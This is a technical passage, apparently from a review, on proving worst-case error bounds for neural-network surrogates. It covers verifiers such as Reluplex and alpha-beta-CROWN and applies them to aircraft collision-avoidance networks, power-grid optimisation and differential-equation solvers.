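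The two-neuron network has four combinations of neuron states. When the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, $y = x$ and $x$ lies between 0 and 1. When the states are reversed, $y = -x$ and $x$ lies between −1 and 0. The other two combinations are possible only at $x = 0$. The maximum of $y$ is therefore 1, so no input breaks the limit of 1.5.

The solver's speed depends on how many neurons need a 0–1 variable. If $u \le 0$ the neuron is always inactive, and if $l \ge 0$ it is always active, so neither case needs the variable. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough ranges for each neuron with a fast method, then use a slower, tighter one only where the rough range doesn't settle whether the neuron is always active or always inactive. Their verifier handled image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits, it found a change of at most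 0.1 per pixel that causes a misclassification for 4.38% of the test images, and proved that no such change exists for the rest.

Each of these proofs covers a small box around one image, in which most neurons never change state. In one experiment, computing the neurons' ranges over all possible images instead of over the small box raised the average time per image from 3.5 to 58 seconds. Verifiers can handle far fewer neurons in a surrogate, because its certificate has to cover the whole operating range.

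### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex also gives an exact answer, but it is a satisfiability solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values meets a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs without trying both states of each one.

The Reluplex paper also uses the two-neuron network as its running example. Suppose we ask whether some $x$ between 0 and 1 gives a $y$ between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables, and at first does not enforce the link between them. It starts with every variable at zero, which makes $y$ too small, so it raises $y$ to 0.5. Since $y$ is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, one output must rise to 0.5 as well. That neuron's input is still zero, but a ReLU with an input of zero must output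 zero, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, which forces $x$ to be 0.5. The second neuron's input is now −0.5 and its output is zero, as a ReLU requires. All conditions now hold, and Reluplex has found a solution without guessing either neuron's state.

Reluplex splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same neuron five times. In the example, the split proves that $y$ cannot reach 1.5 on $[-1,1]$, because either $x$ or $-x$ would have to be 1.5, which is a contradiction in both cases. In larger networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons often determined the states of all the others.

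Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on the 45 small ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLUs. One property requires that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, in a specified range of positions and speeds. Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks to which it applied. Some properties applied to many networks and others to only one, which made 171 property-network pairs. Reluplex found 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and ran out of time on five pairs. The 41 proofs of the slowest property took about 110 hours in total.

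Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violate the same property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score of the five advisories when the intruder is far away and much slower. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they can score a turn better than "clear of conflict" even then. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable, which means the property was too strict. Writing down the right limits is part of certification, and a proof gives no protection against a limit that is too lax. The ten properties also leave most of the networks' behaviour uncovered, and each concerns a single advisory in a single state, not the flight path that follows.

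Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest. Within a year, Tjeng's team reported speeds 100 to 1,000 times higher on image classifiers. Reluplex also used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues did not claim that it was strictly sound. But the ACAS Xu proofs showed that a program can establish facts about every input of a network designed for an aircraft, which the 1.5 million simulated encounters could not do.

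### Bounds in place of exact answers

Bound propagation is faster than exact verification but less precise. In its simplest form, interval arithmetic, the verifier passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. In the two-neuron example, $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$, so each neuron's output lies in $[0,1]$ and their sum lies in $[0,2]$. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5, because interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent when they in fact share the same $x$ and cannot both output 1.

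Linear bound propagation keeps track of this dependence. It replaces each ReLU whose state is uncertain with two straight lines, one above it and one below:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line is also what remains of the integer encoding if the solver lets $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, $l=-1$ and $u=1$, so the first neuron is at most $(x+1)/2$ and the second at most $(-x+1)/2$. In their sum, $x$ cancels:

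$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1.$$

This proves the limit, and the bound happens to equal the true maximum.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how the method works in deep networks. The verifier starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time. To bound the output from above, it substitutes the upper line for each neuron with a positive weight and the lower line for each neuron with a negative weight. When it reaches the input, it has a linear function that lies above the network everywhere in the domain. Its maximum over a box is easy to compute, because each input takes one end of its range. The pass takes about as long as one backward pass in training. The method works for any operation that the verifier can enclose between linear functions, including sines, products and divisions, so the formula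 can contain parts of the plant as well as the network.

The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line is free, and choosing it well can make the difference between a proof and no result. Take a small tent-shaped function:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1), \qquad x \in [-1,1].$$

It rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 0.5 at $x=0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$. With $\alpha = 0$, the linear upper bound is 1. With $\alpha = 1/4$, it is 0.75, the lowest any slope can give. α-CROWN, a version of the method, searches for good slopes automatically. But if the limit is 0.6, no slope gives a low enough bound, so the verifier has to report "unknown" even though the network's output never exceeds the limit.

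### Branch and bound

The verifier can fix this by splitting the tent's domain at zero. On the left half, both neurons are inactive and $y$ is exactly 0. On the right half, the first neuron is active, so only the second needs an approximation, and $\alpha = 1/2$ gives an upper bound of exactly 0.5. Both values are below 0.6, so this one split proves the limit.

In the two-neuron example, one cut at $x = 0$ lets even plain intervals prove the limit of 1.5. The second neuron is inactive for $x$ in $[0,1]$, so the interval bound there is 1. The first neuron is inactive for $x$ in $[-1,0]$, which gives the same bound. If the limit were 0.9, no number of cuts would produce a proof, and a complete verifier would eventually return an input that breaks the limit, such as $x = 1$.

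Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier computes bounds for a region, discards the region if the bounds prove the limit there, and otherwise cuts it in two. Li and colleagues describe how alpha-beta-CROWN, the leading tool of this kind, usually works. It first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient from many starting points. If that fails, it runs a single pass of bound propagation over the whole domain before it starts cutting. It often cuts along the input for which the slope of the linear bound times the width of the range is largest. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions at once, which is the main reason this approach has overtaken the older solvers on many problems.

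Cutting the input ranges works well for systems with few inputs, but for a power grid with 99 loads, halving each range just once would produce $2^{99}$ regions, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$. For networks with many inputs, the verifier can instead cut between the states of single neurons, as an integer solver does. The β-CROWN method adds this kind of cutting to bound propagation, and a further extension, GenBaB, chooses cutting points for other nonlinear functions, such as the squares and products in power-flow equations.

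### Worst cases on simplified power grids

Venzke and colleagues used the integer encoding to obtain what they describe as the first worst-case guarantees for surrogates of optimal power flow. Their networks had three layers of 50 ReLUs. They had the solver find the largest violation, rather than check only whether one was possible. The solver tracks the largest violation found so far and an upper bound on the violation for any input, and stops when the two match. If it stops early, the upper bound still holds. On a laptop, computing the neurons' ranges took 3.4 minutes on average, and finding the worst cases took 1.4 minutes.

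On the 118-bus grid, the largest violation of a generator limit for each input averaged 8.2 MW over the test inputs. The highest value among all 100,000 training and test inputs was 149 MW. The worst case over the whole domain was 998 MW, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. For line overloads on the 57-bus grid, the solver returned a worst case of exactly zero in the same kind of computation, which certifies that no input in the domain causes an overload.

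The gap between the highest sampled value and the worst case grew with the number of loads. For generator limits, the worst case was 1.1 times the highest sampled value on the grid with 3 loads, 5.6 times on the grid with 42 and 7.7 times on the grid with 199. Seven grids are a small set, but this trend would be expected if the worst inputs put many loads at an extreme at once. If 99 loads are sampled independently and uniformly, the chance that every load falls within a tenth of its range from a given corner of the domain is $10^{-99}$.

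The team found direct evidence that the worst cases lie at the edge of the domain. Without retraining the networks, they recomputed the worst case with each load limited to between 68% and 92% instead of 60% and 100%. Every worst-case figure on the three grids they examined fell below 20% of its original value. They conclude that engineers can improve a guarantee by training the network on a wider domain than the one they certify. This may be difficult at the upper end of the range. The team did not go above 100% because the optimisation problem then often has no solution, so an engineer who wants a certificate up to full load would have few training examples above that level.

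The solver also returns the input that causes each worst case, which helps with repairs. In 18 of 35 trained networks, the worst generator violation occurred at the slack generator, which makes up any difference between the predicted generation and the demand. In 24 of the 35, the worst line violation occurred on a line connected to that generator.

Supporters of the statistical view can object that a worst case with dozens of loads at opposite extremes will never happen, because loads in a region rise and fall together. The integer encoding can partly address this because its domain can be any region bounded by linear inequalities. Engineers could exclude implausible combinations by limiting the difference between neighbouring loads, but they would then have to defend those limits as part of the certificate. The alpha-beta-CROWN verifier accepts only boxes as domains, so Li and colleagues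 write such restrictions into the property, in the form "either the input is outside the region or the limit holds".

### Neurons fixed from the data

One simplification weakens the guarantee that Venzke's team gives. To reduce the number of 0–1 variables, they fixed the state of neurons that were always active or always inactive on the training and test data, which were 56.5% of the neurons on average. But a neuron that stays inactive on 100,000 inputs may still become active on another input in the domain.

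Suppose a surrogate with one input on $[0,1]$ contains the term $50{,}000 \times \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9999)$. The term is zero up to $x = 0.9999$ and rises to 5 at $x = 1$. As with the earlier spike, 10,000 uniform samples have a 37% chance of missing the region where it is active. If they do, the engineer fixes the neuron as inactive, and the solver proves a limit that the network breaks. Such neurons matter most at the edge of the domain, where Venzke and colleagues found their worst cases.

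The flaw affects some of their results more than others. When a neuron's variable is set to inactive, the encoding's constraints exclude every input that would activate the neuron, so the solver searches only part of the domain. The 998 MW violation it found still occurs at an actual input, so the true worst case is at least that large, and the finding that sampling underestimates the danger still holds. The certificate for the 57-bus grid is less reliable, because an excluded input could overload a line.

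Tjeng and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing a neuron only if its proved range shows that it cannot change state anywhere in the domain. Venzke's team already computed such ranges for other purposes. If they computed them before fixing any neuron, they could confirm which of the fixed neurons are stable and restore the variables of the rest, though the computation would take longer.

### Training for the worst case

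Verification is easier if engineers prepare for it during training. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues trained networks to have many zero weights and many neurons that keep the same state. The zero weights alone made some intractable verification problems tractable, and the stable neurons made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster. Venzke's team used both ideas and set 80% of their networks' weights to zero.

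These changes make a worst case easier to compute but do not aim to reduce it. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, added penalties to the training objective for violating generator limits or the mathematical conditions for an optimal solution. They applied some of these penalties at random inputs without solving the optimisation problem there, so the network learned from many more points. On the 118-bus grid, the penalties reduced the worst-case generator violation from 572 MW for an ordinary network to between 177 and 246 MW, but training took almost three times as long.

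In the network with the lowest worst case, the average generator violation rose from 0.66 to 3.23 MW and the mean error from 0.68% to 1.01%. An engineer choosing between the two networks by average error would have picked the one whose worst case was more than three times as large. The penalty strengths were chosen to minimise the worst-case generator violation, so some loss of average accuracy was to be expected.

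Penalties at sampled points leave the rest of the domain unchecked until training ends. Giraud and colleagues use bound propagation during training. From the 50th pass through the data onwards, each training step includes a fast linear calculation of an upper bound on the violation of each limit over the whole domain. Training then reduces the average of these bounds along with the ordinary error. The bounds are differentiable functions of the weights, so the training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects them.

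The team worked with the full alternating-current equations, which contain products of voltages and currents as well as the magnitudes of complex numbers. They enclosed each product from above and below with four planes, and approximated the magnitudes with formulas made of maxima and minima, whose error is at most about 8% and in a known direction. The planes fit more tightly when the ranges of voltage and current are narrower. The team therefore trained the network to narrow those ranges first, and added the penalties on generator power only after 300 passes.

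### Proved bounds and observed violations

After training, Giraud and colleagues ran the full alpha-beta-CROWN verifier on the exact equations. The verifier only checks whether a given limit holds, so they searched for the smallest provable limit by bisection. They allowed 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the two larger ones. The procedure counts a limit as not proved if the verifier runs out of time, so the final figure is a safe upper bound but may be far above the true worst case.

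The table gives results for the networks that predict all bus voltages. The "tests" columns show the largest violation among the test inputs, and the "proved" columns show the verifier's bound. The first number in each cell is for ordinary training, and the second is for training with bounds. All values are in per unit, meaning multiples of a reference value such as the nominal voltage.

| Grid | Bus voltage, tests | Bus voltage, proved | Line flow, tests | Line flow, proved | Generator active power, tests | Generator active power, proved |
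|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 / 0.00 | 3.44 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 10.96 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.30 | 68.89 / 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 / 0.02 | 1.32 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.04 | 8.25 / 0.61 | 1.21 / 1.48 | 70.98 / 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 / 0.08 | 2.73 / 0.37 | 0.13 / 0.36 | 5.28 / 0.71 | 3.80 / 3.70 | 171.85 / 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 / 0.05 | 53.0 / 0.35 | 0.09 / 0.08 | 38.33 / 2.12 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 3,820 / 4.66 |

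Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all operating constraints, meaning that they proved a bound for each. After training with bounds, only the bound for line flow on the 57-bus grid is zero in the table. Most of the others are too large for an operator to accept. The team itself says that a voltage violation of 0.35, about a third of the nominal voltage, may be too high for widespread use.

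The bounds fell by a factor of 3 to 800, but the largest violations in the tests hardly changed, and in several cases they rose. The bound of 3,820 on generator power is little evidence of how the ordinary network behaves, because the verifier's approximations had become too loose to be useful. Much of the improvement may therefore be in how easy the network is to verify rather than in how it behaves. The true worst cases lie between the largest violations found in the tests and the bounds, but Giraud's team, unlike Venzke's, cannot say where. The tighter bounds are useful for certification either way, because an engineer can claim only what the verifier can prove.

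The loss of accuracy was moderate. The score for how close the generation cost comes to the optimum fell from 97.8% to 95.8% on the 300-bus grid and from 99.9% to 98.8% on the 118-bus grid, stayed the same on the 57-bus grid and rose on the largest. But the network's predicted voltages also imply a load at each bus, which should match the real demand. On the 793-bus grid, the average match per load fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. Training on this grid took 28 hours instead of 20.

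Some of the remaining violations have known causes. Training lowers the average bound, so a few components can still have a high one. On the 118-bus grid, the bound was below 0.5% of capacity for over 70% of the generator limits, but almost 11% for one generator. Lines with very low impedance also cause difficulty because they turn a small voltage error into a large current error. For one realistic impedance value, a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50. Shrinking the domain did not help these networks much, because the equations that convert voltages into power and current stay nonlinear even over small ranges.

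Giraud and colleagues suggest that operators can clamp generator settings to their limits, so the large bounds on generator power matter less than those on voltages and line flows, which nobody controls directly. However, clamping a setting changes the power balance, and with it the voltages and flows that the other bounds cover. Even without clamping, those bounds describe the state that the network predicts, and the real grid will settle into a somewhat different one wherever the predicted loads do not match demand. The certificate of zero line violations on the 57-bus grid also has this gap, although the predicted active load there matches demand to 98.4% on average.

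### A solver inside the surrogate

The team's other design, which predicts only the generator settings and leaves the rest to a power-flow solver, avoids the mismatch. If the solver converges, power balances exactly at every bus. Training with bounds reduced the proved violation of generator voltage limits to between 0.00 and 0.10 on all four grids, without measurably worsening cost. The bounds on generator active power fell by 45% to 89%. (The paper's text gives at least 55%, but its figures for the 57-bus and 300-bus grids come to about 45%.) On reduced domains, nearly all the remaining violations fell close to zero.

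All these proofs stop at the network's output. Bound propagation has to carry its ranges through a fixed sequence of operations, but a power-flow solver corrects an initial guess until the equations balance, and the number of corrections depends on the input. Engineers could instead give the verifier only the equations that the solver's answer must satisfy, but that leads to mixed-integer problems with quadratic constraints, which quickly become intractable for large networks.

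The design that computes the grid's real state therefore has no proofs for line flows or for voltages away from the generators. On the 300-bus grid, the largest line violation in the tests rose from 1.20 to 1.77 after training with bounds on the generator limits, and the worst possible violation has no proven upper limit. Giraud and colleagues plan to look for certified enclosures of the power-flow solution, which are regions that provably contain the state the solver would reach. A verifier could then analyze the region instead of the solver's steps.

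## Proving how far a surrogate can stray from the function it replaces

A proof that a surrogate never exceeds a fixed limit needs only the network's weights, the domain and the limit. Some certificates need a different claim, that the surrogate stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the reference function over the whole domain:

$$|f(x) - \hat f(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

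The chemical reactor's controller tolerates command errors of up to 0.0051. Its designers needed a claim of this kind but had to settle for a statistical version. Such a claim contains $f$, so the verifier has to analyze the reference function as well as the network.

Bounding the two functions separately gives a poor bound on their difference. Suppose that $f$ and $\hat f$ both equal $x$ on $[0,1]$, so the surrogate is perfect. Separate bounds show only that each function lies between 0 and 1, and therefore that they differ by at most 1. Splitting the domain into 100 equal pieces lowers this bound to 0.01 but takes 100 times the work. Doing better requires tracking how the two functions vary together, and the way to do that depends on the form in which $f$ is available.

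The error is easier to bound for some forms of $f$. If $f$ is a table with nearest-point lookup, it is constant on each cell, so the claim splits into ordinary output limits, one per cell, though ACAS Xu would have 120 million cells to check. If $f$ is a linear optimisation problem, engineers can write its optimality conditions with 0–1 variables and use an integer solver to search for the largest difference. Venzke and colleagues computed an error of this kind for the 57-bus grid, a worst-case distance of 18.6% from the optimal generator settings. If $f$ is a simulator, a nonlinear formula or an experiment, any bound depends on a further assumption about $f$.

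### Covering the domain with samples

If $f$ is a simulator that engineers can run but not analyse, the usual assumption is a limit on how fast the error changes. A function $e$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if $|e(x) - e(z)| \le K\|x - z\|$ for all $x$ and $z$. When every point of the domain lies within a distance $h$ of some tested input, this gives

$$e_{\max} \le \max_i e(x_i) + K h.$$

If $K = 10$, each input ranges over an interval of length 1, and the second term can be at most 0.1, then $h$ can be at most 0.01. In the maximum norm, which measures distance by the largest difference in any one input, test points can be 0.02 apart, so each axis needs 50 of them. Two inputs need 2,500 points and ten inputs need $50^{10}$, or about $10^{17}$. At a microsecond per comparison, ten inputs would take about 3,000 years. If the constant refers to Euclidean distance, the corners of each grid cell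 are farther from its centre, so ten inputs need about $10^{22}$ points.

For a moderate number of inputs, whether the check is feasible depends on how long $f$ takes to evaluate. Seven inputs require $7.8 \times 10^{11}$ points. One processor could compare that many table entries in nine days, but if each evaluation took 0.71 seconds, as the reactor's optimiser did, it would need over 17,000 years.

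The guarantee also requires a value for $K$. Bemporad shows that the error's constant is at most the sum of the constants of $f$ and $\hat f$. Engineers can compute an upper limit for the network's constant from its weights, but the limit for $f$ must come from knowledge of the physics. Estimating it from the steepest slope among the samples would miss the narrow spikes that the covering is meant to exclude. The sum can also be far too large, because it doesn't account for how a good surrogate rises and falls with $f$. If $f$ has slopes of up to 5, even a perfect copy gets $K = 10$. Some functions have no finite constant. For example, the outflow from a tank depends on the square root of the water level, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero.

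### Training against the largest error

Covering only measures a surrogate's worst-case error, whereas minimax regression tries to make it small. The training objective is then the largest error over the training points instead of the mean squared error. A maximum has kinks, which cause trouble for fast optimisers, so Bemporad replaces it with a smooth function of the signed errors $e_k$ at the $N$ training points:

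$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(e^{\gamma e_k} + e^{-\gamma e_k}\right).$$

As $\gamma$ grows, this approaches the largest absolute error.

A network can fit all its training points and still be far off between them, so after each round of training, a global optimiser searches the domain for the input with the largest error. The engineer adds that input and the reference function's output for it to the training set, then resumes training. At the end, the engineer keeps the network from the round with the smallest worst-case error.

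The most demanding of Bemporad's examples is a predictive controller that may change its command by at most 0.5 per step. Its four inputs are two states, a set point and the previous command. A network with 30 hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 initial points and up to 1,000 added ones, had a largest error of 0.065. The same network trained in the usual way on 100,000 random points had a largest error of 0.399, which is most of the change permitted in one step, although its mean squared error was only about twice as high. The whole procedure took 37 minutes, compared with about one to three minutes for each function in the examples with two or three inputs.

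Nearly all of this gain came from the choice of points. When Bemporad trained the network with the smooth maximum on the 100,000 random points, its largest error was still 0.398. One probable reason is that $\gamma$ was 10, the default in these experiments. Where $\gamma e_k$ is well below 1, as it was at most points, the formula behaves like a multiple of the mean squared error plus a constant, so the objective meant to reduce the worst-case error was close to the mean squared error objective.

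Bemporad calls the result a guaranteed bound, provided the optimiser finds the true maximum. He also proves a weaker statement for optimisers that stop early. If both functions have Lipschitz constants, then for any tolerance $\delta$ a finite number of evaluations brings the search within $\delta$ of the true maximum. But an engineer needs the constants to calculate that number, and the proof relies on the evaluated points covering the domain finely enough, so the guarantee again requires the many evaluations needed to cover the domain.

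The experiments stopped each search at 2,000 evaluations. Spread evenly over four inputs, these would give fewer than seven points per axis, with neighbouring values of the two states about 0.9 apart. The results include no tolerance, so 0.065 is the largest error found, and the true worst case may be higher. A refinement has the same limitation. It trains a second network to learn how the size of the error varies, so that the bound can be narrow where the surrogate is accurate. A final global search then determines how much to scale up this network so that it covers the error everywhere, and the bound may be too small if that search misses the worst point.

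### What samples alone cannot show

Even a cleverer search has to cover the input space if all it knows about $f$ is a Lipschitz constant and the values at the points it tries. Suppose that every value so far has been zero. The function may be zero everywhere, or it may contain a pyramid 0.1 high with sides of slope 10 and a base 0.02 wide in each direction. With ten inputs, there is room for $50^{10}$ such pyramids side by side. If the search has tried fewer points than that, at least one of the bases has no tried point inside it, and $f$ could have a pyramid there pointing up or down. Whatever the surrogate predicts at the center of that base, it is wrong by at least 0.1 in one of the two cases.

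So $10^{17}$ samples are enough for an allowance of 0.1, and with fewer, no method can guarantee an error below 0.1 for every function with this constant. Choosing each point based on earlier answers does not help, because every answer is zero until a point lands inside the pyramid. Under a uniform distribution, a missed pyramid adds only about $10^{-19}$ to the average error, so a few thousand samples can certify a low average while providing almost no information about the maximum.

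A ReLU network can represent such a pyramid exactly, so it does not help to know that the reference function is itself a network of moderate size. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) quantifies how many training samples any training algorithm needs to guarantee a given accuracy at every input, when the target functions include all ReLU networks of a given architecture. It concludes that guaranteeing high accuracy in this sense is intractable. Learning theory usually concerns expected error, which the paper considers insufficient for security-critical applications and computational science.

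Results of this kind show that samples alone cannot guarantee a surrogate's accuracy in advance for every function in a large class. They do not show that any particular surrogate is bad, since a function from engineering practice may be much smoother than the worst member of the class, depend strongly on only three of its ten inputs, or rise steadily with each input, as braking distance does with speed. They also do not rule out proving an error bound for one trained network by using more information about $f$ than its values.

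### When the reference function is a formula

Engineers often have the plant's equations, and many plant models are only a few lines long. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) uses such equations to simplify safety proofs for nonlinear plants. It replaces them with a small ReLU network, proves a bound on the difference between the two, and then analyses the network, treating the difference as a disturbance.

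The method alternates between training and checking. After each round of training, dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, takes the equations of both the plant and the network and searches for an input at which the two differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If it finds one, that input and points sampled nearby join the training set, and the network trains again. The loop resembles Bemporad's but ends with a proof of the bound, because dReal reports that no such input exists only after covering the whole continuous domain by symbolic reasoning.

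This route needs no Lipschitz constant. Abate and colleagues certified networks for two models whose equations contain a square root or a cube root, which has infinite slope at zero. They then completed safety proofs for these models that the established tool Flow\* could not handle. However, $f$ must be a small formula that the solver can process. The six models had one to three variables, and the networks had at most 28 hidden neurons. The complete computations, including the safety proofs, took between 19 seconds and about five minutes. The checking step took the most time, and Abate and colleagues name its complexity as one of the two obstacles to larger problems.

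Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, speed up that step by removing the nonlinear formula from it. They divide the domain into boxes, and in each box they replace $f$ with its tangent plane at the centre $c$ plus a proven range $R$ for what the plane leaves out:

$$f(x) \in f(c) + J(c)(x - c) + R,$$

where $J(c)$ contains the slopes of $f$ at $c$. The comparison now involves a linear function and a ReLU network, which is a problem that Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, can solve. If Marabou finds no violation, the box is certified. If it finds one, the program evaluates the true $f$ at that input. A real violation goes into the report, while a false alarm means that the plane was too crude, so the program halves the box and tries again.

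The function $f(x) = x^2$ on $[-1,1]$ shows why tangents need fewer pieces than a covering. In a box of half-width $r$, the tangent at the centre differs from $f$ by at most $r^2$, so ten boxes with $r = 0.1$ keep the difference within 0.01. A covering needs 400 points for the same allowance, because $f$ and a faithful surrogate both have slopes of up to 2, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 4 for the error. With tangents, a linear part of $f$ needs no division, and the program halves boxes mainly along inputs that enter the equations nonlinearly.

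The table shows results for networks with three layers of 64 neurons, on an ordinary desktop processor. The tolerance is the proven bound on the error in each rate of change.

| Model | Variables | Tolerance | Time with tangents | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.007 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 0.012 | 19 s | over 1 hour |
| Exponential system | 2 | 0.04 | 3.9 s | over 1 hour |
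| Steam governor | 3 | 0.06 | 69 s | over 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | not stated | 95 s | over 1 hour |

For the water tank, 0.007 is about 0.25% of the range of $f$, tight enough for many uses. The spacecraft result is harder to judge. Mathiesen and colleagues do not report their tolerance, and a loose one would make the proof easy. The seven variables are five states and two commands, but one state, the angle around the Earth, appears in none of the equations, so each output depends on at most six variables.

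When a proof fails for the whole domain, the boxes still show where the surrogate is certified. In one test, a network predicted 50 future states of a two-variable system from its starting point. Its mean squared error in validation was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. With a tolerance of 0.1, about twice that, the program certified 99.03% of the domain in under three minutes and returned 29 counterexamples. These came from two starting points near a corner of the domain, each of which led to several predictions with errors above the tolerance. An engineer could retrain with more data near the corners or exclude the uncertified boxes from the domain. If starting points are uniformly distributed, the same result proves, without any random tests, that the failure probability is at most 0.97%.

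### When the reference function is another network

Some surrogates replace a larger network that is too slow or takes up too much memory, so the verifier has a complete description of $f$. Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, run the two networks side by side on the same input. If one has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values along unchanged until the other has finished. A last layer then subtracts one output from the other. The combined network outputs $f(x) - \hat f(x)$, so any method for bounding a network's output also bounds the error. Exact methods add no looseness to the bound, but interval arithmetic does because it ignores the fact that both halves share an input, as in the example of the perfect copy.

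Large networks remain difficult to certify even when they have few inputs. Mathiesen and colleagues compressed a network with 4.2 million parameters, trained on the three-variable Lorenz equations, to one with 67,000. A ReLU network has no second derivatives from which to compute the range $R$, so they used bound propagation to obtain linear bounds on the large network. The check, with a tolerance of 0.6 on a domain 60 units wide in each direction, took 89 hours and used 3.5 million boxes. The certificate covers only the difference between the two networks, so it does not include any error the large network makes in approximating the Lorenz equations.

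### Surrogates for differential equations

A surrogate that predicts a temperature or flow field often approximates a solution, with no known formula, to a differential equation. Engineers can still substitute the surrogate's output into the equation and measure how far the two sides differ. This difference, called the residual, can be computed without knowing the true solution.

Turning a residual into an error bound requires a second ingredient. Suppose that the true solution satisfies $u' = -u$ and that a surrogate's output $v$ starts from the same value. Its residual is $r = v' + v$, and subtracting the two equations shows that the error $w = v - u$ satisfies $w' = -w + r$. If $|r|$ never exceeds $\rho$, then

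$$|w(t)| \le \rho\,(1 - e^{-t}) < \rho.$$

For the equation $u' = u$, the same steps give $|w(t)| \le \rho\,(e^{t} - 1)$, which at $t = 10$ is about 22,000 times $\rho$. An error bound based on the residual therefore requires a proven limit on how much the equation amplifies mismatches, as well as a limit on the residual everywhere. Training a network on an equation's residual evaluates the residual only at sampled points, and it can spike between them.

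Several groups have developed bounds of this type. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) reviews them, including rigorous upper bounds for networks trained on an equation's residual and a method for neural operators that uses bound propagation to certify residuals and errors over a whole domain. Dovelos's own method certifies one output at a time, without a guarantee for the whole domain.

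The test problem is to find the electrical impedance of an electrode in contact with heart tissue, which is about 94 ohms in the standard case. The surrogate predicts the voltage and current throughout the tissue and blood. A checking program first confirms that the voltage takes the prescribed values at the electrode and at ground, and that the current conserves charge exactly. Two classical principles then bound the impedance. For a given applied voltage, the true voltage field dissipates less power than any other admissible field, so the predicted field gives a lower limit. For a given total current, the true current pattern also dissipates the least power, so the predicted pattern gives an upper limit. The true impedance lies between these limits however bad the prediction is, though a bad prediction gives a wide interval. The checker accounts for rounding errors and needs neither the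 network's weights nor a reference solution.

Dovelos trained small networks to predict the coefficients of 6 or 12 typical field patterns taken from conventional solutions. In 18 tests inside the training range, the certified intervals were at most 0.0021% wide. In 14 tests outside it, they were 0.3% to 25% wide and all contained the true value. Conformal intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% covered 17 of the 18 values inside the range but none of the 14 outside it, where the inputs were no longer exchangeable with the calibration data.

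Neural operators, the usual design for virtual sensors, did much worse. One had a median error of 0.36 millivolts on a one-volt field inside its training range, yet its certified intervals were at least 1,000 times as wide as the impedance. The bound depends on power, which depends on how steeply the voltage changes. Near the electrode's edge, the grid cells are a few nanometres thick, so an error of 0.1 millivolts across one cell creates an enormous false field. Retraining the operator to reduce the error in power narrowed the intervals about tenfold, but they were still far too wide to be useful. Dovelos trained these operators on 32 or 64 solutions without tuning them, so better ones may exist.

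He also tried a standard bound that multiplies the residual by a constant of the equation. When he constructed the current by the method that takes the least computation, the bound gave no finite upper limit on the impedance for any of the surrogates, or even for the conventional solver's accurate solution. Almost all the residual came from two cells at the edge of the electrode.

A prediction from the small networks takes about a millisecond and the check takes about a second, which is too slow for a fast control loop but fast enough for an operator's display. The theorem behind the check applies only to linear, steady problems of a particular type, and the evidence so far comes from one such problem. To know before installation that every output will be accurate enough, an engineer still needs an error bound over the whole domain.

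### When only experiments are available

Sometimes there is no equation or simulator, only measurements of a plant. Evaluating $f$ at a chosen input then requires another experiment, and every measurement contains noise. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, point out that network verifiers bound what a trained network can output, not how far it is from an unknown function.

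A bound is still possible if engineers know a Lipschitz constant $L$ for $f$ and a limit $\eta$ on the noise. Let $\tau$ be the measured input nearest to $x$, and suppose that the surrogate also has constant $L$ and reproduces the measurement at $\tau$. Between $\tau$ and $x$, each function can change by at most $L$ times the distance, in opposite directions at worst, so

$$|f(x) - \hat f(x)| \le 2L\|x - \tau\| + \eta.$$

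If the surrogate's output at $\tau$ differs from the measurement there, the engineer has to add the absolute difference to the bound. Such bounds are called distance-aware because they grow as the input moves away from the data.

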